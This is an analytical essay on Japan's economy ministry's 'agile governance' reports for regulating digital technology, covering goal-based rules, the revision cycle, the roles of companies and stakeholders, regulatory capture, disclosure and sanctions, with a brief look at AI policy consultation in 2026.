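# Japan's agile governance model for regulating digital technology

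## What agile governance is and why Japan's economy ministry proposed it

Agile governance is a way of making and revising rules for digital technology. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set it out in three reports between 2020 and 2022. Government, companies and citizens agree on the results they want, such as safe cars or privacy for personal data. The law states those results and leaves companies free to choose how to reach them. All three groups then keep checking what happens in practice and revise the methods, as well as the goals when circumstances change.

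METI proposed agile governance to replace the usual arrangement, in which a legislature writes detailed duties for one industry, officials inspect companies periodically, and regulators or courts punish violations. METI (2020) argued against that arrangement in *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*, the first of the three reports.

### The problem METI saw

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for a society that integrates digital and physical systems. The term dates from the government's 2016 science and technology plan. It is called 5.0 because it follows hunter-gatherer, farming, industrial and information societies. It is built on cyber-physical systems, in which software collects data from the physical world through sensors, analyses it and uses the results to act on that world. In its third report, METI used bank lending to explain the change.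 In the information society, banks stored balances and loan histories electronically, but a person still decided who got a loan. In Society 5.0, the bank's system can estimate the chance of default and reject an applicant without human involvement.

Japan was still some way from this in 2020. In the second report, METI cited a ranking that placed the country 27th of 63 economies for digital competitiveness, and it treated the move away from paper forms and personal seals as a late arrival at Society 4.0. The wish to catch up is evident throughout the project. METI wrote in 2020 that law should support economic development and "not stand in the way of innovative technologies and services".

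METI counted more than 240 Japanese laws that regulate a particular kind of business in the traditional way. In METI's view, such laws worked when society changed slowly, people collected the data and made the decisions, and business stayed within national borders. Digital systems undermine all of these conditions, and METI described the resulting problems at each stage of regulation.

The first problem is with rule-making. Japan's Installment Sales Act capped credit with a uniform formula based on criteria such as income and household size, while lenders were developing software that scored each borrower from purchase histories. A law that prescribes the formula excludes a method that may judge risk better. Regulation is also divided by industry. An app that sells a single ticket for trains, buses and taxis also handles payments and personal data, so several ministries each oversee part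 of it, but none oversees all of it.

Digital technology is also hard to monitor. With yearly inspections, a fault can go undiscovered for most of a year, and an inspector cannot easily tell from outside what a program does. METI cited Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that lowered the emissions reading during tests. The deception went undetected for about six years. Enforcement is difficult too, because courts look for someone at fault. They may find no one when a self-learning system causes an accident, or may find a company beyond the reach of Japanese law.

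In a preface, Noriyuki Yanagawa, the University of Tokyo economist who chaired the group behind the reports, summarized much of this as two problems. Japan amends its laws slowly, Yanagawa suggested, perhaps because lawmakers are so anxious to avoid mistakes. Officials also know less than companies about what the companies' systems do. Yanagawa acknowledged that the second problem is old, and that international banking rules have long assumed that banks know more than their supervisors.

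METI supported this diagnosis with reasoning and well-chosen cases, but it did not measure how often Japanese laws lag behind technology or for how long. Some of the cases also support more than one conclusion. The government did respond to credit scoring in March 2020, when the Cabinet adopted a bill to let card companies use the new methods once the minister had certified them. Volkswagen broke a clear rule by cheating on the test, and replacing the rule with a broader goal would not have exposed the software any sooner. The case is a reason for better inspection, and it is a problem for a model that relies more heavily on what companies disclose about themselves. METI's answer was to add duties to disclose, monitoring with real-time data, and outside audits where the risk warrants them.

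### Where hard law and soft law fit

METI's 2020 design combines hard law, meaning legal duties that the state can enforce, with soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and principles that carry no legal penalty. Hard law sets the goals, but a goal in ordinary language, such as "ensure safety", gives a programmer little guidance. METI therefore proposed that companies write non-binding guidelines and standards together with officials, engineers, users and others. These would link the statute to the software code and help companies reach the goals.

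In its second report, METI expanded the idea of a guideline to include software, such as a free tool that builds compliance into any program made with it. Small firms stood to benefit most, because few can afford to work out compliance alone.

George Shishido, a law professor and the group's vice chair, insisted in the first report that the aim went beyond deregulation. Shishido wanted "goal-based laws and regulations" that secure human rights, fairness and safety. On this reading, the rules become shorter and more general but remain legally binding.

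METI also saw drawbacks. It warned in 2021 that when goals and procedures change quickly, it becomes harder to rely on hard law and on scrutiny by judges, so supervising authorities have to publish their policies and codes of conduct more actively. The main complaint against statutes was that they change too slowly, but METI added that guidelines, which officials can revise faster, offer "no fundamental solution" to the speed of technical change.

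### What METI means by governance

METI's second report defines governance more broadly than the usual sense of how a state or a company runs itself. Governance there means the design and operation of technical, organisational and social systems by the people with a stake in them, to keep risk at an acceptable level while getting the most benefit. Examples include an encryption scheme, a company's audit department, a statute and the pressure of public opinion.

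Two terms in the definition carry most of the weight. METI defines risk in the standard engineering way:

risk = likelihood of harm × size of harm

"Acceptable" means that the people exposed have good reason to put up with the risk. The reason may be procedural (the company disclosed the danger, discussed it with those affected or obtained their consent) or substantive (the danger is minor, the benefits outweigh it, or victims will receive compensation). For METI, stakeholders include even passers-by filmed by a security camera and pedestrians who cross in front of a self-driving car. METI does not aim for zero risk, which it considers practically impossible in systems this complex.

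The definition does not settle who decides when the maker of the car finds a risk acceptable and the pedestrian does not, and METI conceded that nobody can realistically involve every stakeholder. The formula also works only when the likelihood can be estimated. METI separated risks that a company can calculate from "uncertainties" that even leading specialists cannot foresee, and it acknowledged that the line between them would be hard to draw at first.

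METI set three aims for governance in the first report, a year before it published this definition, and illustrated each one in the third report.

Governance for innovation means rules that allow useful new services. Japan's Hotel Business Act left it unclear whether people could rent out their homes and spare rooms to travellers. A new Home-Sharing Business Act made the practice explicitly legal in June 2018. METI partly credited the change to operators who had already earned trust with their own safeguards.

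Governance of innovation means controlling the dangers that new technology brings. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a plan for a digital district in Toronto that would collect data on residents' daily lives. Residents and campaigners objected, and the plan collapsed in May 2020. According to METI, it failed because the company could not show people a trustworthy system for handling the data.

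Governance by innovation means using technology to govern. Plants covered by Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act normally have to shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, plants with connected sensors and an advanced risk management system have been able to run for up to eight years without shutting down, though they still have to carry out the inspections.

METI wanted all three together because it believed that removing rules would leave new risks uncontrolled, while adding rules would slow innovation. A member of the public who commented on the draft of the third report objected that the formula put innovation first, when innovation is only a means to people's well-being. METI replied in its *Governance Innovation Ver.3* (2022) summary of comments that it did not treat innovation as the highest goal and that the final goals were happiness and liberty.

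### The three reports and their authors

The project began in June 2019, when Japan hosted the G20's trade and digital ministers and their joint statement called for "governance innovation". METI then set up its Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0, according to The Living Library's *Governance Innovation ver.2*. The group's reports came out on 13 July 2020, 30 July 2021 and 8 August 2022, according to METI's *Report "Agile Governance Update" Compiled* (2022).

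The first report diagnosed the problem and set out a framework. The group divided regulation into rule-making, monitoring and enforcement, considered what government, companies and individuals could each contribute to these, and made sixteen proposals.

In its second report, *A Guide to Designing and Implementing Agile Governance*, the group named the model "agile governance", a term the World Economic Forum already used, and gave it a repeating cycle of analysis, design, operation and review. The group also argued that goals such as privacy and fairness shift in meaning as technology and society change, so a government cannot fix them once and adjust only the methods. The first report had not stressed this point. The group also applied the cycle beyond regulation, to company management, public infrastructure, markets and citizens' activities.

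Readers then asked for an overview and practical instructions. The third report, *Agile Governance Update*, provided both, with worked examples and a section on incentives that might encourage companies, officials and citizens to take part. METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022), a short official summary of the series, presents the three reports as moving from the need for a new model to its design and then its use. METI's *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会(第 19 回) 議事次第* (2023), the agenda of the group's nineteenth meeting, lists a further draft report for discussion in February 2023.

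Thirteen people signed the first report as members of the group. Six were lawyers, four of them professors and two in private practice. The others were two economists, a specialist in systems design, a partner in an audit firm and three company executives, including one from the electronics group NEC. The membership grew to 24 for the second report and 37 for the third, mostly by adding professors, lawyers and executives. METI officials ran the secretariat, and one of them, Hiroki Habuka, led the work on all three reports. The ministry and its advisers were closely linked, and two officials later became members themselves. Keita Nishiyama, who headed the responsible METI bureau during the first report, joined for the second after moving to a university. Habuka also later moved to a university and joined the group.

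None of the three membership lists includes anyone from a consumer organisation, a trade union or a civil liberties group. The 2022 list includes the head of a nonprofit, but that nonprofit promotes cooperation between industry and universities. The 2022 list also includes the lead counsel of Airbnb Japan, which has an interest in the home-sharing law that METI presented as a success.

Participants' affiliations did not determine what they argued, and some of the sharpest doubts came from within the group. METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会(第 5 回) 議事録*, the minutes of the fifth meeting, covers the revision of the first draft. Commenters had complained that the group had too few computer scientists. Shishido said the draft was right to give individuals and communities a role but weak on how to strengthen it, and without that the text would look like a statement of industry's interests. Nishiyama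 observed that such panels gather people who know the technology on offer, and that suppliers are the wrong people to define what value it should deliver. Another member, the criminal law scholar Tatsuhiko Inatani, warned that unless the group dealt with the power passing to private companies and their programs, it would be producing mere economic policy.

These doubts matter because, under goal-based rules, the debate is about goals rather than methods. If companies hold most of the seats when the parties choose the goals and judge the results, they gain freedom over methods and give up little in return. METI acknowledged this risk in 2020, writing that governance by business is prone to conflicts of interest and lacks the democratic process behind a law.

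One question is whether agile governance suits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. All three reports predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and their examples are credit scoring, self-driving cars and factory sensors. In these cases a society can survive an error and correct the rule afterwards, and METI asked societies to tolerate failures and learn from them. That advice is much harder to follow if a single failure could be very large, or if models change faster than anyone can finish reviewing them.

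The other question is whether agile governance has served mainly to justify voluntary rules. The 2020 design left the choice of methods open but set goals that the law would enforce. A government could leave out the enforcement, publish guidelines, and cite the need for flexibility whenever someone asks about binding goals. Whether Japan did this with AI depends on which duties it made binding and what happened when guidelines alone fell short.

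## How the governance cycle works and who takes part

Habuka, who led the work on METI's reports, described agile governance as a framework with two pillars: a cycle of repeated revision and a multistakeholder approach. In the multistakeholder approach, government, companies, individuals and communities make and monitor rules together. Habuka called this "horizontal", in contrast to the "vertical" approach in which government alone writes the rules. The two pillars depend on each other because the participants supply the information used in each revision.

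### The six steps

METI borrowed the word "agile" from software development, where programmers build a product in rounds that usually last between a week and a month, adjusting its requirements as they learn. METI expected a governance cycle to generally take longer, and to involve many people besides the product's customers, because it has to serve aims such as human rights. Any organisation that runs a system can go through the cycle, including a ministry or a community group.

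One of METI's own cases, on unmanned construction machines, helps show the steps. Japan's construction industry is short of workers and its skilled operators are retiring, so it is interested in driverless machines run by AI. These machines need a substitute for the driver who watches for people nearby. METI suggested closing the work area to people and fitting sensors that stop the machine when somebody enters. METI described only this hazard and safeguard. The rest of the example, including every number, is illustrative.

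The cycle begins with an analysis of conditions and risks. A contractor with an unmanned excavator, for example, would study the site, the accident records and the manufacturer's test results. It would also study the law and the market, since METI counts legal and market changes as changes in conditions. The contractor would then list the hazards, ranking the risk of the machine hitting a person first.

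METI divided the next step, goal setting, into three tasks: identifying everyone with an interest in the technology, working out how it helps or harms each of them, and deciding how to balance those effects. For the excavator, the people concerned include site workers, the client, the insurer and the regulator. Suppose they settle on a limit of one missed stop for every 1,000 times a person enters the closed area.

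The contractor then designs a system of technology, rules and organisation to meet the goal. The technology might be laser scanners and cameras, the rule might be that nobody enters without permission, and the organisation might include a safety officer who can shut down the site.

In the fourth step the contractor operates and monitors the system, and the machine logs each entry and each stop. The contractor also has to disclose its goals, its design, the remaining risks and the results to anyone the system may affect, and explain how an injured person can obtain redress. All the later steps depend on data from this one, but METI acknowledged that many Japanese companies were poorly equipped for it. Their departments ran separate, heavily customised computer systems, so managers could not bring the data together, and real-time monitoring had made little progress.

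The fifth step is evaluation, in which evaluators compare the results with the goal and decide whether the system needs a new design. METI wanted several groups of stakeholders to take part and to agree on how much proof they need. The proof can range from the company's own declaration to certification by an outside body.

Finally, the participants analyze the conditions and risks again and consider whether the goal still makes sense, then either confirm it or set a new one. METI noted that people will often move back and forth between steps, for instance when they attempt a design and find that a goal was unclear.

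### The inner and outer loops

These steps form two loops. In the inner loop, the contractor designs, operates, evaluates and designs again, improving the means while keeping the same goal. METI compared this with PDCA (Plan, Do, Check, Act), which companies have long used to improve their operations. The outer loop adds the renewed analysis and the possible change of goals. According to METI, this outer loop and the duty to explain oneself to outsiders distinguish agile governance from PDCA.

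Suppose that people enter the closed area 2,000 times in six months and the excavator fails to stop six times. The rate is then

6 ÷ 2,000 = 3 missed stops per 1,000 entries,

which is three times the limit. The log shows that all six failures happened when dust blocked the cameras. Nothing is wrong with the goal, so this is a matter for the inner loop. The contractor could add another safeguard that METI mentioned, electronic tags in the workers' gear that the machine can detect. If the tag reader misses one person in 100, and misses them for reasons unrelated to dust, the combined rate becomes

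0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 3 missed stops per 100,000 entries.

The multiplication is valid only if the two sensors fail independently, which the contractor would have to check in the next round.

Now suppose the contractor starts using the excavator for street repairs. The new safeguard does not protect pedestrians, because they do not wear tags. They also have had no safety training and never agreed to be near the machine. The system may still meet its original goal for workers, so an evaluation against that goal would show no problem. The contractor would discover that the goal covers too few people only in the outer loop, when it looks again at who is at risk. It would then have to consult residents, set a goal for the public and probably put up barriers.

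Companies can also abuse the outer loop. When the log showed three missed stops per 1,000 entries, the contractor could have raised the limit to five and declared success. METI partly guarded against this by saying that a change in conditions does not necessarily justify a change in goals, and by treating the goals in legislation as a minimum for the goals companies set themselves. Neither safeguard helps much if the law only requires companies to "ensure safety", because a contractor can argue that five missed stops are safe enough. Outsiders therefore need to know when and why a company has changed a target.

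### Which goals can change

METI arranged goals in a hierarchy. At the top are the ultimate goals of happiness and liberty, which nearly everyone shares but are too abstract to guide a design. Below them are core values, such as privacy, physical safety and fair competition, and fundamental institutions, such as democracy. People agree that these matter but interpret them differently. At the bottom are concrete objectives, which each organisation sets for itself. METI expected these to cause the most controversy. The limit on missed stops is a concrete objective that serves the core value of physical safety.

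Even the ultimate goals can take on new meanings. People have usually understood liberty as freedom from interference, but METI thought this was no longer enough because hardly anyone can now avoid the influence of digital technology. It added a second sense, in which people are free when they can choose, by their own values, which technological influences they live under.

Changes to core values have more immediate consequences. Privacy law has traditionally relied on consent, but METI pointed out that few people read privacy policies, and that some have no real choice because they cannot do without the service. It suggested redefining privacy as either a right to enough information and choice to make consent meaningful, or a right to have whoever holds the data manage it properly. The first strengthens the individual's power to refuse, while the second could allow a company to use data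 without asking, as long as it handles the data well. METI saw some merit in allowing this where the use serves the public and the risk to the person is small. A person who objects to the use itself would be worse off, however carefully the company stored the data.

Goals also conflict. For example, greater transparency in a system that handles personal data can endanger privacy, so the people running the cycle have to balance the two and may need to adjust that balance later.

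In 2022, METI narrowed the scope of its 2021 report, which could have been read as leaving every right open to constant revision. It explained that values protected by the Constitution develop slowly, through long public deliberation, and that rapid cycles belong at the level of particular services, such as a network of delivery drones. But it also expected values that a few participants had worked out for one service to spread more often to society as a whole. METI presented this as a way for the public will to reach the system more directly, but it could equally let the people who design a drone network shape what everyone else later regards as normal.

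### Six principles for designing a system

Since goals and methods can both change, METI set six principles that every design should satisfy.

The first is transparency and accountability. Long terms of service and fragments of source code do not count as explanation. METI preferred videos, or simulations that let users see what a system does. People also need enough options of adequate quality. Competition should normally provide these, but where there is only one provider, users should have choices within its service. Stakeholder participation means involving different groups from the earliest stage of design and again when something goes wrong. Inclusiveness means that people unfamiliar with digital technology can use a system and recognise its risks.

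METI's fifth principle, the appropriate allocation of responsibility, concerns who answers for harm and leads into its proposals on liability and penalties. The last principle is the availability of remedies, which is especially important in this model because METI asked society to tolerate failures, and each failure harms someone. METI listed three routes to redress: a complaint to the provider, settlement through a neutral third party, and the courts. It wanted people to be able to use these procedures online, since lawsuits are slow and expensive and most disputes are small. It also proposed insurance so that people would be compensated promptly.

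### Layers, and the task of fitting them together

A contractor alone cannot make unmanned excavators safe. METI described five layers of governance, each with its own cycle. The table again uses the excavator to illustrate them.

| Layer | Who runs the cycle | What they work with | Excavator example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Managers, engineers, auditors | Products, internal rules, audits | An automatic stop and a log of entries |
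| Regulation | Legislators and ministries | Laws, standards, guidelines | A duty to keep people clear of moving machines |
| Infrastructure | Public bodies and companies together | Shared software, hardware and technical standards | One tag format that all machines can read |
| Market | Buyers, investors, workers | Purchases, contracts, reviews | Clients choose contractors with fewer missed stops |
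| Social norms | Individuals and communities | Votes, public opinion, voluntary projects | Residents oppose unmanned machines near a school |

The layers can get in each other's way. A law that prescribes one type of camera would prevent the contractor from adding tags. If clients never see the safety record, they can't reward a good one. METI called the work of combining the layers "governance of governance". The participants decide which goals belong in law, which risks companies should manage, and where everyone needs shared infrastructure. They then review that division as they review everything else.

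In METI's standard example of such a division, a law sets the required level of safety or fairness, companies choose how to meet it, and customers and communities keep judging the results. Where companies need to cooperate, government or a neutral body brings them together to build the infrastructure. METI would vary this division with the danger. Companies could choose their methods by default, but METI accepted detailed legal rules for nuclear power plants, where an accident could be catastrophic. It thought many low-risk technologies could be left to the market.

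Digital services complicate the division because they combine functions from several providers. A combined transport app, for example, needs at least identification, matching, payment and the transport itself. Checking the whole chain would be too much for any one provider, so METI proposed that each be responsible for its own function and able to rely on the others' assurances. METI also warned that systems that work properly on their own can fail once connected, so it wanted the combinations reviewed too. That requires an organisation that can see how all the systems work together.

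METI recommended specialised public agencies for this, open to experts and stakeholders from many fields. Japan had set up a Digital Architecture Design Center for this purpose in May 2020, inside a government agency for information technology. In 2022 METI put more emphasis on companies, saying that the discussions should be neutral but that companies should help lead them because they know more about new technology. It did not explain who would decide which risks the law should cover if companies and residents disagreed. That decision is among the most important in the model because it determines how much of the rest is voluntary.

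### Why companies have the central role

METI gave companies the central role because they hold most of the data needed for evaluation. It concluded that they could monitor themselves more effectively and cheaply than government could. It called this co-regulation, in which companies share responsibility for governance instead of only being subject to it.

In METI's division of roles, companies go from "rule-taker to rule-maker". They help to write the rules, monitor their own compliance and explain what they do. Government is no longer the sole author of the rules and becomes a facilitator that brings people together, offers incentives and builds the infrastructure that others have to trust. METI says individuals and communities should seek out good information, consider several points of view and express their values actively. This is demanding for people with other jobs, whereas a large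 company can pay staff to do it.

METI illustrated the company's role with an online marketplace. The operator sets itself six goals: good matches between buyers and sellers, fair competition among sellers, fair terms between itself and the sellers, privacy, consumer protection, and quick resolution of disputes. It then chooses measures for each, such as appointing a chief privacy officer or disclosing the main factors that decide a product's position in search results.

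Several of these goals suit the operator, because buyers avoid a marketplace full of fraud. But fair terms for sellers conflict with the operator's interests, because it earns more when the terms favour it. METI recognised this conflict elsewhere in the same report, observing that the largest platforms increasingly dictate terms to users and businesses and have little incentive to stop unless they face legal sanctions or ruinous damage to their reputation.

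### The objection about capture and democratic control

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body that should control an industry comes to serve it instead. METI's model appears to increase the risk of this, because officials who cannot follow a company's systems have to rely on the company to tell them which risks exist, which goals are realistic and whether it has met them. Companies' superior knowledge makes them efficient monitors, but it also makes it hard for anyone to notice when they monitor badly. The problem can recur in every cycle of agile governance, because the company's data also informs the next set of goals.

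The objection also applies to democratic accountability. Members of parliament may vote for a law that requires unmanned machines to be "safe", but the decisions that matter to a pedestrian, such as how many missed stops to accept, are made later and outside parliament. A voter who dislikes the result may not know who chose it. Detailed statutes have faults, and lobbyists influence them too, but the public can read them and see who voted for them.

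METI discussed regulatory capture only in connection with its liability scheme. The scheme depends on distinguishing calculable risks from unforeseeable uncertainties, and a company would gain by having its accidents classed as unforeseeable. METI expected the problem mainly at the start and thought it would fade as experience accumulated. That is plausible for a stable technology with many similar accidents, but less so for one that keeps changing, as METI expected, because each new kind of accident would again raise the question of whether it was foreseeable.

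More broadly, METI proposed that participants check one another through disclosure and participation. Listed companies in Japan must "comply or explain", meaning they follow each principle of a corporate governance code or say why they have not. METI wanted them to "comply and explain", so that even a company that follows the rules would have to describe its goals, its risks and how it handles those risks. Investors, customers and communities could then respond. METI also proposed neutral bodies to check the accuracy of what companies disclose.

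Some evidence on how well disclosure works comes from METI's own 2018 survey on the corporate governance code. Half of the responding companies said they would comply as far as possible rather than explain, and 28% said they complied only formally and had yet to put some measures into practice. A duty to explain can therefore produce paperwork without much change in conduct. METI concluded that companies should explain more, but companies that comply only formally can also give explanations that don't reflect what they do.

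METI's account of Facebook shows that ordinary disclosure can fail to reveal a company's own evidence of harm. In 2021 a former employee accused Facebook of knowing that its services could cause harm and failing to act. According to the documents, the company's research had found that 17% of teenage girls said Instagram made eating disorders worse. METI sensibly took the case as an argument for protecting whistleblowers, but the case also shows that the public depended on one person to learn of the danger.

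In a footnote, METI exempted trade secrets and other sensitive information at the core of a company's business from disclosure. Companies would still explain in plain terms how a system affects people, what risks it carries and how they run it. This is reasonable for a pedestrian, who does not need the excavator's source code. But an independent evaluator may need the details that the company withholds, and the exemption does not specify how the evaluator would get them.

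METI's most promising answer is to collect evidence outside the company. It suggested requiring providers to carry insurance and having insurers pool and share accident data. An insurer that covers many contractors could spot an unusually dangerous excavator even if its owner reported nothing. This would work best for accidents that lead to claims. Companies would still have to report near-misses themselves, such as a missed stop that injures nobody. METI also suggested a certification body that would make data sharing a condition of certification.

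The Digital Platform Transparency Act, which came into force in 2021, comes closest to METI's design in practice. Large platforms that the government designates must disclose their trading terms and submit a report assessing their own conduct. The minister responsible for METI reviews the report, hears from business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. The government then expects the platform to improve voluntarily. Companies still supply much of the information, but the law requires them to report, which gives people with opposing interests an account they can dispute.

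### Participation in practice

In 2022 METI wrote that people had few opportunities to influence policy other than by voting. They could comment on draft policies or request official documents, but neither had affected the administration enough. Shareholders and consumers individually had little influence over companies.

METI pointed to newer methods, in particular Decidim, free software that residents can use to propose and discuss local policies. Kakogawa, a city in Hyogo Prefecture, became the first in Japan to adopt it, under an October 2020 agreement with the civic technology group Code for Japan. METI had reported a year earlier that in Barcelona anyone with an account can make proposals and join the discussion, but only registered residents take part in decisions. METI offered these cities as examples of what is possible and did not report which decisions had changed as a result.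 Local planning is also easier for residents to judge than the inner workings of an AI system.

Businesses have more direct channels. METI listed three national programmes under "involvement in regulatory design". A company can ask to test a new technology that current rules obstruct, to find out in advance whether a rule applies to its plans, or to get an exception for itself. All three serve people who want to start or expand a business. The list has no equivalent procedure for residents worried about the same technology, who must rely on general consultation.

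METI included consumer groups in some forums. Consumer groups, platform associations and government agencies all attended the preparatory meetings for a public-private council on online marketplaces, which began in November 2021. This was more balanced than METI's own Study Group, which had no member from a consumer organisation.

A dispute in June 2026 shows that consultation can disappoint businesses as well. The government had published a draft of its AI Basic Plan, which sets the direction of national AI policy, and promised in it to pursue "responsible agile governance" more actively. In 新経済連盟's *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), sent to the Cabinet Office on 23 June, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, said that the government had allowed less than a week for comments, which was too short to learn what industry thought. It acknowledged that the consultation was optional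 but asked for about a month. It added that it had already complained about a similar procedure for the government's earlier guidelines on the proper development and use of AI.

This account comes from one group, which wanted more influence for its members and managed to submit 25 separate comments in the time available. Still, the group has a policy department and represents the participants on whom METI's model relies most. If it struggled with the deadline, a small charity or a residents' association would probably have found it harder. The complaint is also evidence against the simplest version of the capture objection, in which industry dictates policy to officials, but it shows little about other routes of influence. In a passage the group quoted, the government promised to hear from experts on an advisory panel and to work closely with industry and universities, without mentioning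 consumers or citizens' groups.

Some of the difficulty comes from the model itself. Frequent revision requires frequent consultation, and every month spent collecting comments delays the next version. Officials can save time by shortening the consultation, but they then lose outside knowledge, which was METI's reason for consulting.

The association also wanted self-regulation under guidelines to remain the basis of AI policy, with lighter liability for companies that follow the guidelines. It opposed any rule that would in effect require companies to disclose trade secrets, in which it included detailed system architecture and the content of training processes. METI had already exempted trade secrets from disclosure in 2021, but it had relied on disclosure to keep companies honest when they monitored themselves. The more technical detail companies can withhold as trade secrets, the more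 an outside evaluator has to take their word for how an AI system works.

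## Goal-based rules and how they are enforced

METI's model relies on companies answering for the results of their systems, even if they keep the workings secret. Because the model takes much of the detail out of legislation, the goals that remain must be clear enough to follow, and the consequences of ignoring them must be serious enough to deter companies. In 2020 METI worked through what this approach means for rule-making, compliance, monitoring and enforcement.

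### Rule-making: from method to result

Prescriptive rules list the steps a company must take, such as installing particular equipment or inspecting it at set intervals. Their main advantage over goal-based rules is that an official can check each step.

Japan had tried goal-based rules on household products before METI developed a general theory of them. Under the laws on electrical appliances, gas supply and liquefied petroleum gas, the state used to specify the size, shape and materials of each item. Ministerial ordinances now specify only the performance that safety requires, and manufacturers may achieve it with designs that regulators did not anticipate.

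METI argued that the purposes of law, such as protecting life and property, change more slowly than technology, so a law that states only its purpose stays current for longer. Goal-based rules also let regulators vary what they require, and METI wanted companies with a strong influence on society to take greater care and those that pose smaller risks to have a lighter burden.

In 2021 METI added that goals should be set by function instead of by industry. Many existing rules were written on the assumption that a person is present, and they leave part of the safety work to that person's judgement. A rule that only requires "a driver", for example, relies on the driver for functions it doesn't list, which might include seeing a pedestrian, deciding to brake and helping after a crash. Before a machine can take over, officials have to break the job into its functions and decide how much risk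 to accept in each.

METI described the drawbacks of removing detail from the rules. Officials gain wide discretion, so a company can't easily tell what the law prohibits. Companies without specialists struggle to justify their choices, and some companies will do too much while others do too little. Courts face a related difficulty. A judge can check a credit limit against a statutory formula in minutes, but to decide whether a scoring program was "fair", the judge must first work out what fairness requires, because the legislature left that open.

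### Standards and safe harbours

METI's answer was to put the detail into guidelines and technical standards. The appliance laws show how this can work. Private bodies draft standards, such as the Japanese Industrial Standards, that describe ways of meeting the ordinance. The government checks these drafts and announces the ones it accepts. Manufacturers can then use the accepted standards to judge whether their products meet the legal requirement.

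This resembles a legal safe harbour, a course of action that the authorities accept in advance as sufficient. A manufacturer may still use a method other than the standard if it can show that the result is as safe.

The laws on banking, payment services and moneylending instead provide for certified self-regulatory organisations, which gives an industry's own rules a place in the legal system. According to METI, guidelines written by the government fit more easily into the legal system and make action against violators more likely, but private groups know more about actual practice and can respond faster when it changes.

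METI wanted guidelines to stay optional, no matter who writes them. It warned that officials who enforce a guideline as if it were law could hinder innovation just as a detailed statute does. Companies should therefore be able to depart from a guideline, or act where none exists, as long as they meet the legal goal and explain how.

In practice, this freedom may be less useful than it appears. A company that uses a new method instead of the approved one loses certainty about whether it complies, and has to persuade a regulator and perhaps a judge that it does. Small companies, which METI particularly wanted to help, are the least able to pay for that argument, so many will follow the guideline even if it isn't binding.

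Safe harbours can also discourage companies from looking for dangers that the guideline missed. METI made this criticism of existing law in 2022, writing that companies could best avoid legal risk by complying formally and doing no further risk management. A safe harbour that protects any company with the right paperwork would recreate this problem, especially once the guideline falls behind the technology. To prevent that, the safe harbour would need an expiry date, or an exception for companies that knew of a danger and did nothing.

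The appliance laws are good evidence for METI's approach to physical safety, because a laboratory can test whether a heater catches fire. Privacy and fairness have no equivalent test that everyone accepts. People who write a standard for fair credit scoring have to choose between competing ideas of fairness, so they make part of the policy that the statute left open. In these areas, standards give companies more certainty but don't settle who should make those policy choices.

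### Compliance and monitoring

A goal-based rule requires a company to show that its own design achieves the goal, whereas a prescriptive rule requires it to do what the rule lists. METI therefore wanted companies to "comply and explain".

METI considered having regulators read companies' source code, algorithms and data instead, but doubted that officials could judge from these whether a system was legal. It also saw a high risk to trade secrets and fundamental rights. It preferred that companies back their explanations with assurance suited to the stakes. A company's internal checks may be enough where people are content with them. Where a regulator has to rely on the explanation, METI favoured assurance from a third party that follows established standards. It accepted that the law could require disclosure or an external audit for important matters, as the law already does for the accounts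 of listed companies.

METI wanted regulators to monitor companies using live data. For example, a bank's systems could connect to the regulator's, so that officials could look up what they need and the bank would write fewer reports. Officials could then concentrate on the riskiest activities. This requires both sides to keep data in formats that the other's machines can read. In 2021, METI acknowledged that even finance, the most advanced field, had not yet adopted this approach at full scale.

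METI supported its case for software that tracks rules with a Thomson Reuters count of 56,624 changes to laws and regulations worldwide in 2019, or 217 every business day. Companies want such software because there are so many changes to follow. The same volume is a reason not to revise rules more often, as agile governance would, because someone in each company has to read each revision and decide whether to change the product.

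### Three Japanese cases

The High Pressure Gas Safety Act ordinarily requires gas plants to shut down every year, but "super-certified" facilities may run for up to eight years between shutdowns.

The scheme mixes approaches. The yearly stop remains the default, and a company is exempted only if it satisfies the authorities beforehand. The conditions METI listed cover equipment and management but not a measured level of safety. The case therefore supports METI's argument that better monitoring can replace a crude rule, but it provides less evidence about purely goal-based law. METI also gave no accident figures for the certified plants, which would be the most direct test of whether the exemption is safe.

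The 2018 home-sharing law dealt with a different problem. It was unclear how far the Hotel Business Act applied to home-sharing. Operators adopted voluntary safeguards first, but it took a statute to settle that question. METI did not say whether the new law mainly sets goals or prescribes methods, so the case is better evidence for updating old laws than for goal-based drafting.

Certification in the sharing economy relies much more on soft law. The Sharing Economy Association, Japan, an organisation of companies that provide sharing services, runs a certification system based on its own rules, which follow government guidelines. A third party assesses whether a service is safe and credible, and the results are public. The system is meant to attract more users to certified companies. METI mentioned no legal penalty for companies that fail or never apply, so the incentive is commercial. It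 is probably stronger for a little-known new service than for an established platform that can attract customers without certification.

### What METI wrote about sanctions

In these cases, companies earn permission, trust or customers. METI's proposals for companies that fail to meet a goal make its intentions clearer, because companies could treat a goal as mere advice if there were no consequences for missing it.

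In 2020 METI wrote that "adequately effective penalties and liabilities need to be in place" when companies break the law. It wanted penalties to depend on the harm to society and the extent of the risk, rather than be uniform for each type of conduct. Shishido, the group's vice chair, wrote in the preface that courts and similar bodies that punish companies after violations are "obviously a part of governance innovation". He expected civil and criminal law to become more important as industry-specific laws relied less on detailed duties.

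METI took a broad view of penalties, which included publishing violations, which can damage a company's sales and access to finance, and excluding violators from government contracts. METI thought such measures could reach foreign companies that Japanese authorities cannot easily prosecute. A government that dislikes fines could cite this view, but it would still need a law for companies to violate, even if it only published the violations.

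By 2021 the proposals were tougher. METI suggested "sanctions that companies will see as threats", including fines based on turnover and certificates that a company would lose if convicted. It reasoned in a footnote that a company will spend enough on prevention if the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty could threaten its survival. METI also proposed that the authorities waive or greatly reduce the sanction for a company that discovered a problem itself, reported it, cooperated with investigators and took effective steps to prevent a repeat.

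A simple calculation shows how large the reduction has to be. Let F be the full penalty, p the chance that the authorities discover a cover-up, and r the share of the penalty that a company still pays after reporting itself. A company that cares only about the money will report if

r × F < p × F, or r < p.

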